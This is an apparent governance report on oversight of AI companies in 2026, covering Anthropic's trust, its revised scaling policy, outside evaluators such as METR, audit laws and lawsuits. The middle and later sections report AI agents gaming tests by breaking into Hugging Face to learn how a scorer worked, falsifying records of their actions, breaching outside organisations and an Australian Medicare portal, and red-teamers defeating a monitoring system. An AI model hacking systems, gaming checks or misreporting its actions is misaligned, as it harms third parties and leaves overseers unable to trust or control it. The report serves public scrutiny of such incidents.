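Before Anthropic's listing in November 2026, the trustees could apparently fill four of the seven board seats without the founders' consent. Their appointments are the best evidence of how they understand the job, because outsiders don't regularly hear about any other part of their work.

### Three years of appointments

The table lists each change since Anthropic introduced the Trust, and the number of trustees and of sitting Trust-elected directors after it.

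| Date | Change | Trustees | Trust-elected directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Kanika Bahl, Paul Christiano, Jason Matheny, Zach Robinson and Neil Buddy Shah are the first trustees | 5 | 0 |
| December 2023 | Matheny leaves | 4 | 0 |
| April 2024 | Christiano leaves | 3 | 0 |
| May 2024 | The Trust elects Jay Kreps | 3 | 1 |
| May 2025 | The Trust elects Reed Hastings | 3 | 2 |
| June 2025 | Richard Fontaine joins | 4 | 2 |
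| January 2026 | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joins; Bahl and Robinson leave | 3 | 2 |
| February 2026 | Chris Liddell joins the board | 3 | 3 |
| April 2026 | The Trust elects Vas Narasimhan | 3 | 4 |
| May 2026 | Kreps resigns | 3 | 3 |
| July 2026 | Ben Bernanke joins | 4 | 3 |
| August 2026 | Cuéllar leaves | 3 | 3 |
| October 2026 | Christopher Stubbs joins | 4 | 3 |

The Trust has five seats, but since its first few months it has had fewer than five trustees, and for most of that time it has had three. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Matheny, who runs the policy research institute RAND, stepped down to avoid conflicts with RAND's work. Christiano left for a government institute that tests AI models and joined OpenAI's safety committee two years later.

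Cuéllar's departure is more troubling. He is a former justice of the California Supreme Court who co-led the study behind SB 53, the state's AI safety law. After about six months as a trustee, he became Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, reporting to Daniela Amodei, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*. There is no evidence that the prospect of the job affected his work on the Trust. But unless he and Anthropic agreed on the job within a day, they were discussing it while he was still supposed to be a check on its managers. Governments often make former regulators wait before they work for companies they regulated. No such rule for trustees is publicly known.

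The trustees' expertise has also changed. Christiano was a leading researcher on alignment, and Robinson came from effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI disasters. At the listing, the trustees were Shah, who runs a global health organization; Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve; and Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. Stubbs helped discover that the expansion of the universe is accelerating and belongs to a group of scientists that advises the US government on defense (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). He can surely follow technical evidence, but none of the four is known mainly for work on AI safety, which supports Mowshowitz's description of the Trust as "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

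Of the directors the Trust elected, Kreps co-founded a data software company, Hastings co-founded Netflix, Liddell worked in the Trump White House, and Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis. Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines. His experience is the most relevant, because drug companies have to show that a product is safe enough before they can sell it.

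### A short-lived majority

When Anthropic announced Narasimhan's election on 14 April 2026, it said that directors appointed by the Trust now made up a majority of the board. Anthropic had not said who elected Liddell when it announced his arrival in February, but loops worked out by elimination that the April claim is true only if the Trust did.

The Trust was probably entitled to a majority much earlier. Under the 2023 schedule, it was due to get one by 2027, or sooner if Anthropic raised enough money. Anthropic had raised $7 billion by December 2023, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. Press coverage in 2024 said the Trust would become entitled to a majority in November of that year. If that was right, the trustees took about seventeen months to use the power, and for the first six months only one of their appointees was on the board.

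Anthropic gave reasons in 2023 for letting the Trust's power grow in stages, but those reasons don't explain why the trustees waited to use it once they had it. The most likely explanation is that suitable directors were hard to find. The three part-time trustees needed people who could oversee a fast-growing technology company, had no conflict of interest and wanted the job. Anthropic had needed a year to find its first trustees. The trustees may also have been content with the board as it was.

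The Trust's directors held their majority for less than seven weeks, until Kreps resigned in May. Loops presumes he had a conflict of interest. His seat was still empty on 7 October, and no successor is known to have been announced since. Anthropic nonetheless described the Trust's directors in its prospectus as a majority of the "authorized" members of the board, a count that includes empty seats.

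For several months the trustees could have chosen Kreps's successor themselves, but after the listing they needed the nominating committee's consent. If the seat was still empty on 19 November, the trustees had missed their last chance to install a fourth director on their own.

### The pledge to pause

The clearest test of the Trust came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the first version, published in September 2023, the company sorted models into safety levels by how much harm they could do and set safeguards for each level. It promised to stop training more capable models if the safeguards were not ready, except in an extreme emergency, such as a bad actor scaling up recklessly.

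Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). Anthropic built the new policy around Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out its plans for safety work, and Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models.

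Anthropic mainly argued that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones set the pace, which may make the world less safe. This argument has some merit, since one company's pause might delay dangerous models by only a few months. A company that doesn't expect to keep a promise also does better to withdraw it openly than to break it later.

But the new condition excuses Anthropic from pausing when the race is close, which is when every company is most tempted to cut back on safety. Anthropic also judges for itself how large its lead is. It took a similar position with investors eight months later. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the company will admit embedded outside evaluators even if other companies don't, but will not otherwise slow down unless the industry does too.

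In 2023 Anthropic had given almost exactly this kind of conflict, between careful checks and being first to market, as an example of what the Trust was for. Under the old policy the board had to approve any change after consulting the Trust, which had no veto. In February 2026 there were only three trustees, and Cuéllar had been in office for about a month. The directors they had elected held at most three of the six filled seats. If the trustees had elected a majority of the board in late 2024, those directors could have rejected the rewrite on their own.

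The Trust has made no known public statement for or against the change. The nearest thing is a remark by Robinson when he left in January. In an Anthropic announcement (2026), he said he was impressed by how well the commitment of Anthropic's leaders and trustees to safety had "endured" as the company grew. He may or may not have known that the pledge was about to be dropped.

The rewrite may have given the trustees one useful power. According to *The Filing*, a thesythesis.ai blog post about the listing, the Trust can request an external review of the Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. That would let the trustees get a second opinion without relying on managers. But the blog is a weak source, and there is no known public example of such a request.

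### The breaches and the pauses

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to real systems. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that the models broke into three outside organizations during misconfigured evaluations, some as early as April. One of the models, Mythos 5, produced a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

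On 31 August, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had since halted external cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, paused the riskier environments in which it trains models by reinforcement learning. It also planned an independent review with METR, the research group that had investigated the attack on Hugging Face. In September, Reuters reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident.

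Anthropic could therefore still slow down after dropping the pledge. But the company chose these pauses itself, as OpenAI had chosen its own that summer, and they covered particular activities for a limited time. The public record doesn't show whether the trustees demanded them, approved them or heard about them afterwards.

Cuéllar's move to management also came at a bad time for the Trust. Business Standard reported it on 4 August, five days after Anthropic disclosed the breaches. From then until Stubbs joined on 21 October, three trustees were responsible for overseeing the company's response.

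### What the silence could mean

The trustees may simply have agreed with management. When Anthropic announced Fontaine's appointment, it quoted Dario Amodei as saying that democratic nations must keep the lead in responsible AI development. Shah welcomed Cuéllar as a leader who understood AI's role in geopolitical competition. Trustees chosen with these concerns in mind might well think it a mistake for Anthropic to pause alone. Cuéllar's decision to join the company suggests that he, at least, had no deep objection to how it was run.

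Or management may not have asked the trustees. This seems unlikely for the rewrite, since Anthropic's own policy required it to consult the Trust. But a phone call a few days before publication would also count as consultation, and by then the trustees' answer would hardly have mattered. It seems more likely that nobody asked the trustees about the summer's pauses, which managers had to decide on quickly.

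They may also have objected in private. A trustee who did so might have avoided saying so publicly because a quarrel could hurt a company the trustee still thought safer than its rivals, and because the other trustees might not renew the trustee's term. An objection might even have partly succeeded. Outsiders can't rule out that the trustees asked for the power to order reviews of Risk Reports in return for accepting the rest of the policy.

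There is no publicly known case of the Trust overruling management. But if the trustees had objected privately and management had conceded, outsiders would not know, because the trustees would have stayed in office and said nothing, just as they would if they had never objected.

Anthropic could settle much of this without revealing secrets. The Federal Reserve publishes how each member of its interest-rate committee voted. The trustees could at least publish a yearly list of the decisions Anthropic consulted them on and say whether it took their advice.

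### Powerless or only quiet

The defense of the Trust is that it works by appointing directors, so it should leave few visible traces. It influences the company through the judgment of those directors, who meet in private. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who talked to Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, told TheWrap in 2023 that "Stability is a key". OpenAI had just nearly collapsed after its directors acted in the open. On this view, regular public clashes between the Trust and managers would be a sign that the Trust had chosen the wrong directors.

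That seems right, but a trust that did nothing could defend itself in the same way. A smoke alarm that has never sounded may be working or broken, which is why alarms have test buttons, but the Trust has no comparable way to be tested.

Critics have suspected since 2024 that the Trust is powerless, largely because the rules let others override it. Anthropic's public listing gave them a new argument, that the founders have a say over one of the Trust's four directors. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, considers the Trust's authority "watered down", according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026).

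The best reply to the critics is the composition of the board. According to Reuters, at the time of the prospectus Narasimhan and Liddell were the members of the board's safety and risk committee, and Hastings was the lead independent director. The Trust elected all three. If the committee gets good information and takes its work seriously, the Trust has placed directors it chose where a dangerous release would be discussed. According to Kahn, other critics have the opposite worry, that the Trust and the founders together will leave public shareholders little say.

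The trustees have been slow to use the power they had, which is a better criticism than calling them powerless. Nobody is known to have prevented them from electing a majority in 2024 or replacing Kreps before the listing. Discretion may explain why the trust keeps its advice private, but it does not explain leaving a board seat empty for months.

### The five conditions

The trustees have better access to information than most outsiders because they have a contractual right to it and apparently receive briefings. Their ability to use that information is less certain. They are part-time, their chair also runs a global health organization, and the Trust lost its only alignment researcher in 2024. They can reportedly request outside reviews, which would help, especially if they did so regularly.

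The trustees appear independent because none of them holds equity in the company. Cuéllar's move weakens that independence, because future trustees now know that they could get a senior job there. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) reports that Stubbs advised Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences on AI until about three weeks before his appointment and helped it obtain access to Claude. This is a much smaller concern, because choosing a product for one's university creates some goodwill toward the seller but no dependence on it.

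The Trust's claim to standing rests almost entirely on its purpose. When Bernanke joined, Anthropic (2026) described the Trust as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI. The trustees choose their successors after consulting the company, and the people who bear the risk have no part in the choice. All four trustees at the time of the listing came from American institutions, though Shah's organization works mostly in poorer countries.

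The trustees are not known to have published reasons for any judgment about the company's conduct. Their public statements are mostly messages of welcome and thanks when somebody joins or leaves, so other AI companies cannot learn from them what the trustees would refuse to accept.

The trustees' sanction is to remove a director they elected and choose another. No director is known to have lost a seat this way. The threat might still influence directors, but only if they believe the trustees would carry it out. The Trust left a seat empty for months, so directors have little reason to expect a quick replacement.

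## Outside auditors and evaluators

Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's safety committee depend on the companies for most of what they know. An outside evaluator can spend weeks reading logs, testing models and questioning researchers, and could tell them or the public what managers left out. In 2026, companies admitted some evaluators by private agreement, six companies promised the White House they would accept external auditors, and legislators in Illinois and California took up auditing in state law.

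### METR's six days at OpenAI

The best-documented private agreement followed the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. OpenAI asked for an outside analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July and described them in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits.

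The agreement covered seven questions. Six were close to ones METR had proposed for any such incident, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they concealed their actions. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the bad behavior. The agreement excluded whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, how training had produced the behavior, whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective and whether its planned fixes would work. Someone judging OpenAI's leaders would most want answers to the excluded questions, because they concern what the company did and the other seven are mostly about the agents.

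OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records came from the last week of that period. The investigation therefore excluded agents' use of unauthorised message boards in training, which began in May, and their continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that outside evaluators often get limited access and information and little time. METR's investigators saw a lot despite the limits on their work. They got about 1,300 transcripts with the models' raw reasoning, a copy of the agents' main message board, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers. When they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI twice invited them back and supplied more. But they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves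 or run the internal model responsible for about 95 percent of the activity. OpenAI had deactivated that model after the attack and said its own researchers could not use it either.

The investigation changed the public account of the agents' motives. OpenAI had first reported that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal benchmark solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR found that they worked out within hours how to generate the answers they needed, but wrongly believed that an automated scorer would also check their method. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked. Many faced tasks that the permitted method could not solve. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the agents only rarely seemed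 motivated to deceive humans, though they had falsified the record of their actions in more than 7 percent of the transcripts. The falsified entries the team found were small, obvious tests.

The investigators were open about what they could not check. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had carried out about 5 percent of the attack. Sol made errors that the team missed for some time, and its analysis often favored the agents it was reviewing. The team could not rule out that Sol had lied to them, but without it they could not have covered the material in six days.

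OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the work. The team's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version and removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. METR put a notice at the top stating that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. An evaluator would risk its reputation if it made that statement falsely, but nobody outside can verify it.

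OpenAI also commented on the draft. РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки*, citing Reuters, says OpenAI itself changed the structure, tone and emphasis, but METR wrote that its own team made those edits in response to feedback. METR's account is more accurate but only a little more reassuring, because the investigators admitted in a footnote that they knew a report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stood by their conclusions. METR had taken no payment from OpenAI, so the pressure came entirely from the need to be invited back.

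Commenters on the forum LessWrong were harsher about *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*. One praised the people who wrote it but said nobody would call the report independent in any other industry. Another compared it to the review of Altman's dismissal, which is an unfair comparison because WilmerHale's report stayed secret, whereas METR published its evidence and a long list of its own limitations. A third replied that the report was much better than having only OpenAI's account.

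OpenAI published its own report on the same day, without showing it to METR first. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that the outside assessment informed the company's analysis. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate on 30 September about the incident and similar ones across the industry. In October METR published the results of another exercise, in which one of its employees and one from Redwood spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

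### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with continuing access. OpenAI promised to do the same. Amodei wrote that the evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI spoke of "editorial independence".

In negotiations, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as of 5 October, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, which relied on anonymous sources. They worried that evaluators might carry secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having employees observe evaluators at work and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately characterize all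 of its discussions. OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports and said that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

The fear of leaks is at least partly justified, because evaluators hold information that rivals and criminals want. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys earlier in the year. The key worked only for public models, and METR believed the attackers had reached nothing sensitive. But a company employee who watches evaluators at work will also learn which colleagues talk to them. That exposure matters more since October, when OpenAI dismissed a safety researcher who said he was told he had been speaking too much to outside safety organizations. On 14 October, METR asked for private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

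Anthropic announced its terms the next day. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic's employees may speak to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk. The METR employees cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in a few predefined categories, but METR may publicly criticise a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

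These terms are better than OpenAI's in August, when OpenAI could redact anything that was not public. But the exclusion of model architecture may matter a great deal, because a developer could make a model harder to monitor by changing its design so that less of its reasoning appears in readable text. METR would need to know about such a change to judge the risk.

Only METR has this access. Anthropic is building three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier and is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may dispute. Anthropic told Reuters that it requires new firms to get approval while they learn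 how its models work. That is a reasonable precaution against errors, but it also means a new evaluator has to please Anthropic before it can publish freely.

Anthropic has set four conditions for evaluators of its most advanced models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Evaluators need the expertise to notice when a test fails, for instance because a model is pretending to be well-behaved. They also need economic and operational independence, sufficient access, and freedom to publish. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* explains that independent evaluators cannot hold shares in Anthropic or take funding from it. These are good conditions, and Anthropic decides who meets them. Its choice of Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, will be an early test. Accenture announced a partnership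 with Anthropic in 2025 to train about 30,000 of its staff on Claude, so Faculty's parent company has a stake in Anthropic's success even if Faculty's evaluators own no shares.

Anthropic compared its scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station resident examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He argued that they will spend much of their time keeping up with the documents and will see one part of the company's work. A larger difference from bank supervision is that a bank cannot choose its examiners or send them away, and the examiners, unlike METR, work for an agency that can order the bank to change its practices.

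The arrangement has nonetheless produced reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. METR published one on misaligned behavior in high-stakes settings on 20 October and one on automated AI research on 5 November. It had reviewed earlier reports without embedded staff. After reviewing the February report, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to change it, and published both its original and its updated opinion with an account of the differences. Other evaluators should copy that practice because it lets readers see what changed and why. OpenAI admitted its first embedded assessors in November, too recently to show whether they can publish an unwelcome finding.

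### The White House accord

The second route began on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists the companies as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

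The accord's requirements resemble those of financial regulation, where a listed company must maintain internal controls over its accounts, hire an outside auditor and have a board committee to which the auditor reports. But the accord lacks a common standard for auditors to apply and a public body that inspects them. РБК-Україна points out that it also gives no clear instructions for carrying out the independent checks. One company could therefore comply by hiring an auditor who spends two weeks confirming that documents exist, while another could admit a team like METR's at Anthropic.

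The accord gives companies that had made no such promise a reason to hire an auditor. A competitor, a journalist or a senator can now ask Meta or xAI who its auditor is. This pressure is weak, but it takes almost no effort to apply. The board committee might be more useful than the audit if it has the authority to act on what the auditor finds.

The table sets the accord beside METR's two arrangements.

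| | METR at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Auditors under the accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects | OpenAI | Anthropic | Not specified |
| Pay | No fee; free computing worth about $400,000 | No fee, if METR kept to its standard policy | Not specified |
| Access | Data that OpenAI supplied, for seven questions | Similar to internal risk teams, with three exclusions | Not specified |
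| Publication | OpenAI could redact any non-public information | No veto; redactions in predefined categories | Not specified |
| Power to stop work or a release | None | None | None stated |

### Auditors in state law

A company can end a private agreement, and it can ignore a voluntary accord if it accepts some embarrassment. But Illinois SB 315, a state law, requires the developers it covers to undergo outside audits.

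California's two bills deal mainly with who the auditors are. AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would have AI auditors enroll with a state agency, which would also take complaints about their misconduct. The public would at least know who does this work, and an auditor with a record to protect may take more care. Registration alone would not force any company to hire an auditor or change who pays for audits.

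In its original 2025 form, California's SB 813 would have had the state approve private organizations to certify AI developers who volunteered. A certified developer would have gained a defense if someone harmed by its model sued. CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework* describes the version the legislature later passed as an independent verification framework. The idea is that a private body with technical staff can set and update detailed standards faster than an agency can, while the state decides which private bodies qualify.

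Unlike the White House accord, the original bill would have given companies a strong reason to seek certification, through its legal defense. The defense would also have given them a reason to look for the most lenient certifier, and certifiers a reason to be lenient. A state could control this by withdrawing approval from a lax organization, but its officials would have to notice the problem first, and they would be relying on people who know much more about AI than they do.

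A statute can improve on a private agreement by compelling the audit, but it also has to set the audit's other terms. If the company chooses the auditor, pays the fee and is the only one to see the report, the public could learn less from a compulsory audit than it has from METR's voluntary ones.

### Who pays the auditor

METR has a policy of taking no payment from the companies it assesses. Most auditors depend on fees from the companies they audit, and an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to avoid a damaging finding.

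Financial auditors have long faced this conflict of interest. Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after publishing misleading accounts, had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million the year before, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which gave the job of hiring and paying a listed company's auditor to a committee of independent directors, stopped auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, and created a public board to inspect audit firms. It also made an audit firm wait a year before auditing a company that had hired a member of its audit team as chief executive or finance chief.

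Systematic studies disagree about how much fees influence auditors. *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) found that companies that bought more consulting from their auditors were more likely to report profits that just met or beat forecasts. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found that auditors with larger fees were no less willing to warn that a struggling client might go out of business. Its explanation is that the fear of lawsuits and a ruined reputation outweighs the fee. Neither study could compare these auditors with auditors whom clients did not pay, because nearly every listed company pays its auditor.

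Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire and pay private auditors to check their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that instead assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a central pool and had someone else recheck a sample of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants then polluted less. The experiment changed several things together, so it does not isolate the effect of payment, but it is strong evidence that the usual arrangement produces false reports.

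The Gujarat remedy would be harder to apply to AI. A second inspector can measure a chimney's smoke again, but two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model is likely to evade its monitors, with no measurement to settle it. Random assignment also needs many interchangeable auditors, and very few organizations could do what METR did at OpenAI. A central pool of money seems more practical. The companies could pay into it in proportion to their size, and someone else could choose the evaluators and set the terms of access.

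Refusing payment solves only part of the problem. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it can afford to turn down fees. But it needs the companies' permission to do its work, and the footnote in its Hugging Face report shows that this dependence affects it. More than 200 researchers signed an open letter calling for fully independent evaluations, broad access to models and protection for evaluators from retaliation by the companies. One LessWrong commenter wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes and has a legal right to the wreckage and records. Airlines and manufacturers help its investigators establish the facts but don't take part in the analysis.

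A more modest remedy, which could start now, is for OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's trustees to choose the evaluators instead of managers, as independent directors choose financial auditors. Anthropic's Trust reportedly already has a similar power over reviews of the company's risk reports. An evaluator whom the trustees chose would worry less about displeasing the executives, though the trustees also need the executives' goodwill.

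### The five conditions

Embedded evaluators have better information than any other private body discussed in this report. METR's staff at Anthropic can read internal documents, understand them, and talk to the people who wrote them. But there are too few of them to cover the whole company, and they are not allowed to know some facts about the models. The accord and the state laws could bring embedded evaluators to companies that would never have invited METR, but only if they guarantee similar access.

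METR is financially independent but relies on AI companies for access. It can refuse a fee, publish a critical finding and walk away, but it would then no longer have six people inside Anthropic. A commercial auditor would usually depend on the company for both access and income. Familiarity could also be a problem, because people who share an office with a company's staff for a year may start to see risks as the staff do.

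Evaluators have expertise but no public mandate. The people who bear the risk did not choose METR, and METR does not claim to represent them. Its testimony to the Senate let elected politicians question it on the public's behalf, which is probably the closest an evaluator gets to a mandate. A statutory auditor would get some mandate from the legislature that required the audit.

METR does better at publishing its reasons than OpenAI's directors, OpenAI's safety committee or Anthropic's trustees. Its 91-page report on the Hugging Face attack explains how far readers should trust each finding. OpenAI's redactions make the report less informative, and a SecureBio review that Anthropic has to approve counts for less.

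No evaluator can stop a training run, hold back a release or penalise an executive. METR can embarrass a company, which Bovens would count as a sanction, but a company that expects this may not invite METR back. OpenAI's safety committee, which can halt a release, would gain a lot from receiving the embedded assessors' reports directly. It is not publicly known whether the committee gets them, or whether Anthropic's trustees see METR's drafts before the company asks for redactions.

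## Courts, legislatures and regulators that have acted on AI companies

A court or a regulator can order a company to hand over documents, make its executives answer under oath, and penalise those who refuse, whereas METR's staff at Anthropic can read only what the company allows. In 2026 a federal court in California, a parliamentary committee in Australia, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the European Commission all questioned people from OpenAI, and all but the court also questioned Anthropic.

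### Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI

Elon Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years and left its board in 2018, according to IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). He founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023 and sued OpenAI in 2024. His main claim was breach of charitable trust, roughly that Altman and Brockman had accepted donations for a public purpose and used them to build a business. He also accused them of unjust enrichment, and Microsoft of helping. He sought $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal from the leadership and a reversal of the 2025 restructuring, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*.

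Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Taylor, Zilis and Kolter were among the witnesses who testified over three weeks, and Murati also gave sworn evidence. A lawsuit gives each side a reason to look for facts the other would rather keep quiet, and the power to make people answer questions. This case produced much of what the public knows about Altman's candor with his directors, and the best evidence that OpenAI's safety committee has ever delayed a model.

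On 18 May 2026 nine jurors took about two hours to decide that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The law gave him three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Musk said the breach was complete, or at least clear to him, only in 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion and OpenAI removed its cap on investors' profits. OpenAI replied that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that the for-profit company dated from 2019. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had twice refused before the trial to throw the case out on this ground because the two sides disputed the facts, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*.

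The jury was advisory, and the judge adopted its finding two days later. The verdict form put the time limits first, so once jurors found that the claims were late, they did not consider whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose (Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a legal analysis in Chinese). They also did not consider OpenAI's defense that Musk had "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire away its employees for a rival business (Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*). The unclean hands doctrine stops people from asking a court for help with a matter in which they have behaved badly themselves.

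Musk dismissed the result as a technicality, which is a little unfair. Time limits discourage people from holding back a grievance until it becomes useful, and Musk knew OpenAI from the inside. In 2018 he proposed taking control of it, either through a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or by merging it into Tesla. But the public, whom the charity was supposed to benefit, had no say in when he sued, and it never got an answer to his claims because he sued too late.

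Musk promised to appeal, and on 19 May he asked for a separate final judgment so that he could do so while his other claims were pending. When Mondaq's analysis appeared, some time after 10 August, Gonzalez Rogers had not granted one and Musk had not filed an appeal. The xAI appeal reported in the summer concerns a different lawsuit, about trade secrets. Gonzalez Rogers doubted that Musk's remaining antitrust claims were viable in such a competitive market, and in July she appointed a mediator. The mediator has to tell the court only whether the talks took place and whether they settled the case, so the rest of *Musk v. OpenAI* may end without any public finding.

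Even a complete victory for Musk would not have settled whether OpenAI was right to race, because his claim concerned what OpenAI owed its donors. He would have had no such claim if OpenAI had built the same models just as fast while remaining a nonprofit. Nobody could bring one against xAI, which never took charitable donations. Charity law therefore lets courts hold OpenAI to its promise to serve humanity, but it gives them no power over competitors that never made one.

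Lawsuits are also a poor way to deal with risk. A plaintiff generally has to show that they have been injured or are about to be, and most people whom an AI accident might hurt in a few years can't show either. Musk is also a competitor, and his company xAI would probably have benefited if the court had removed Altman and unwound the restructuring. Private suits still have some use, since someone whom an AI system has harmed can sue for damages, and the prospect of paying them should make companies more careful.

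### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and retrieved data that was not public. OpenAI found out in August while looking for other incidents after the attack on Hugging Face. It told the Australian government on 10 September in an email to a publicly listed address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. This was twelve weeks after the breach and between ten days and six weeks after OpenAI learned of it.

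Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in late September. On 6 October a parliamentary committee on AI, with members from Labor, the Liberals and the independents, questioned OpenAI in Sydney. Altman declined to appear, and OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. Anthropic, Microsoft and Google also sent representatives (KBC, *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*).

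Kwon apologised and said that OpenAI's response "was not good enough". He said staff had contacted technical staff at the other end because they treated the breach as a technical matter, and that they had wanted to understand more of the facts first. ACS's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. The government had no independent way of knowing that a foreign company's model had been inside its systems, and it still relies partly on OpenAI's assurance that the model saw no personal health records.

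OpenAI confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state websites, and it informed more than 100 organisations around the world of similar incidents. It was spending over $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of records for more incidents. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, testified that Anthropic had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no such breach of an Australian government site.

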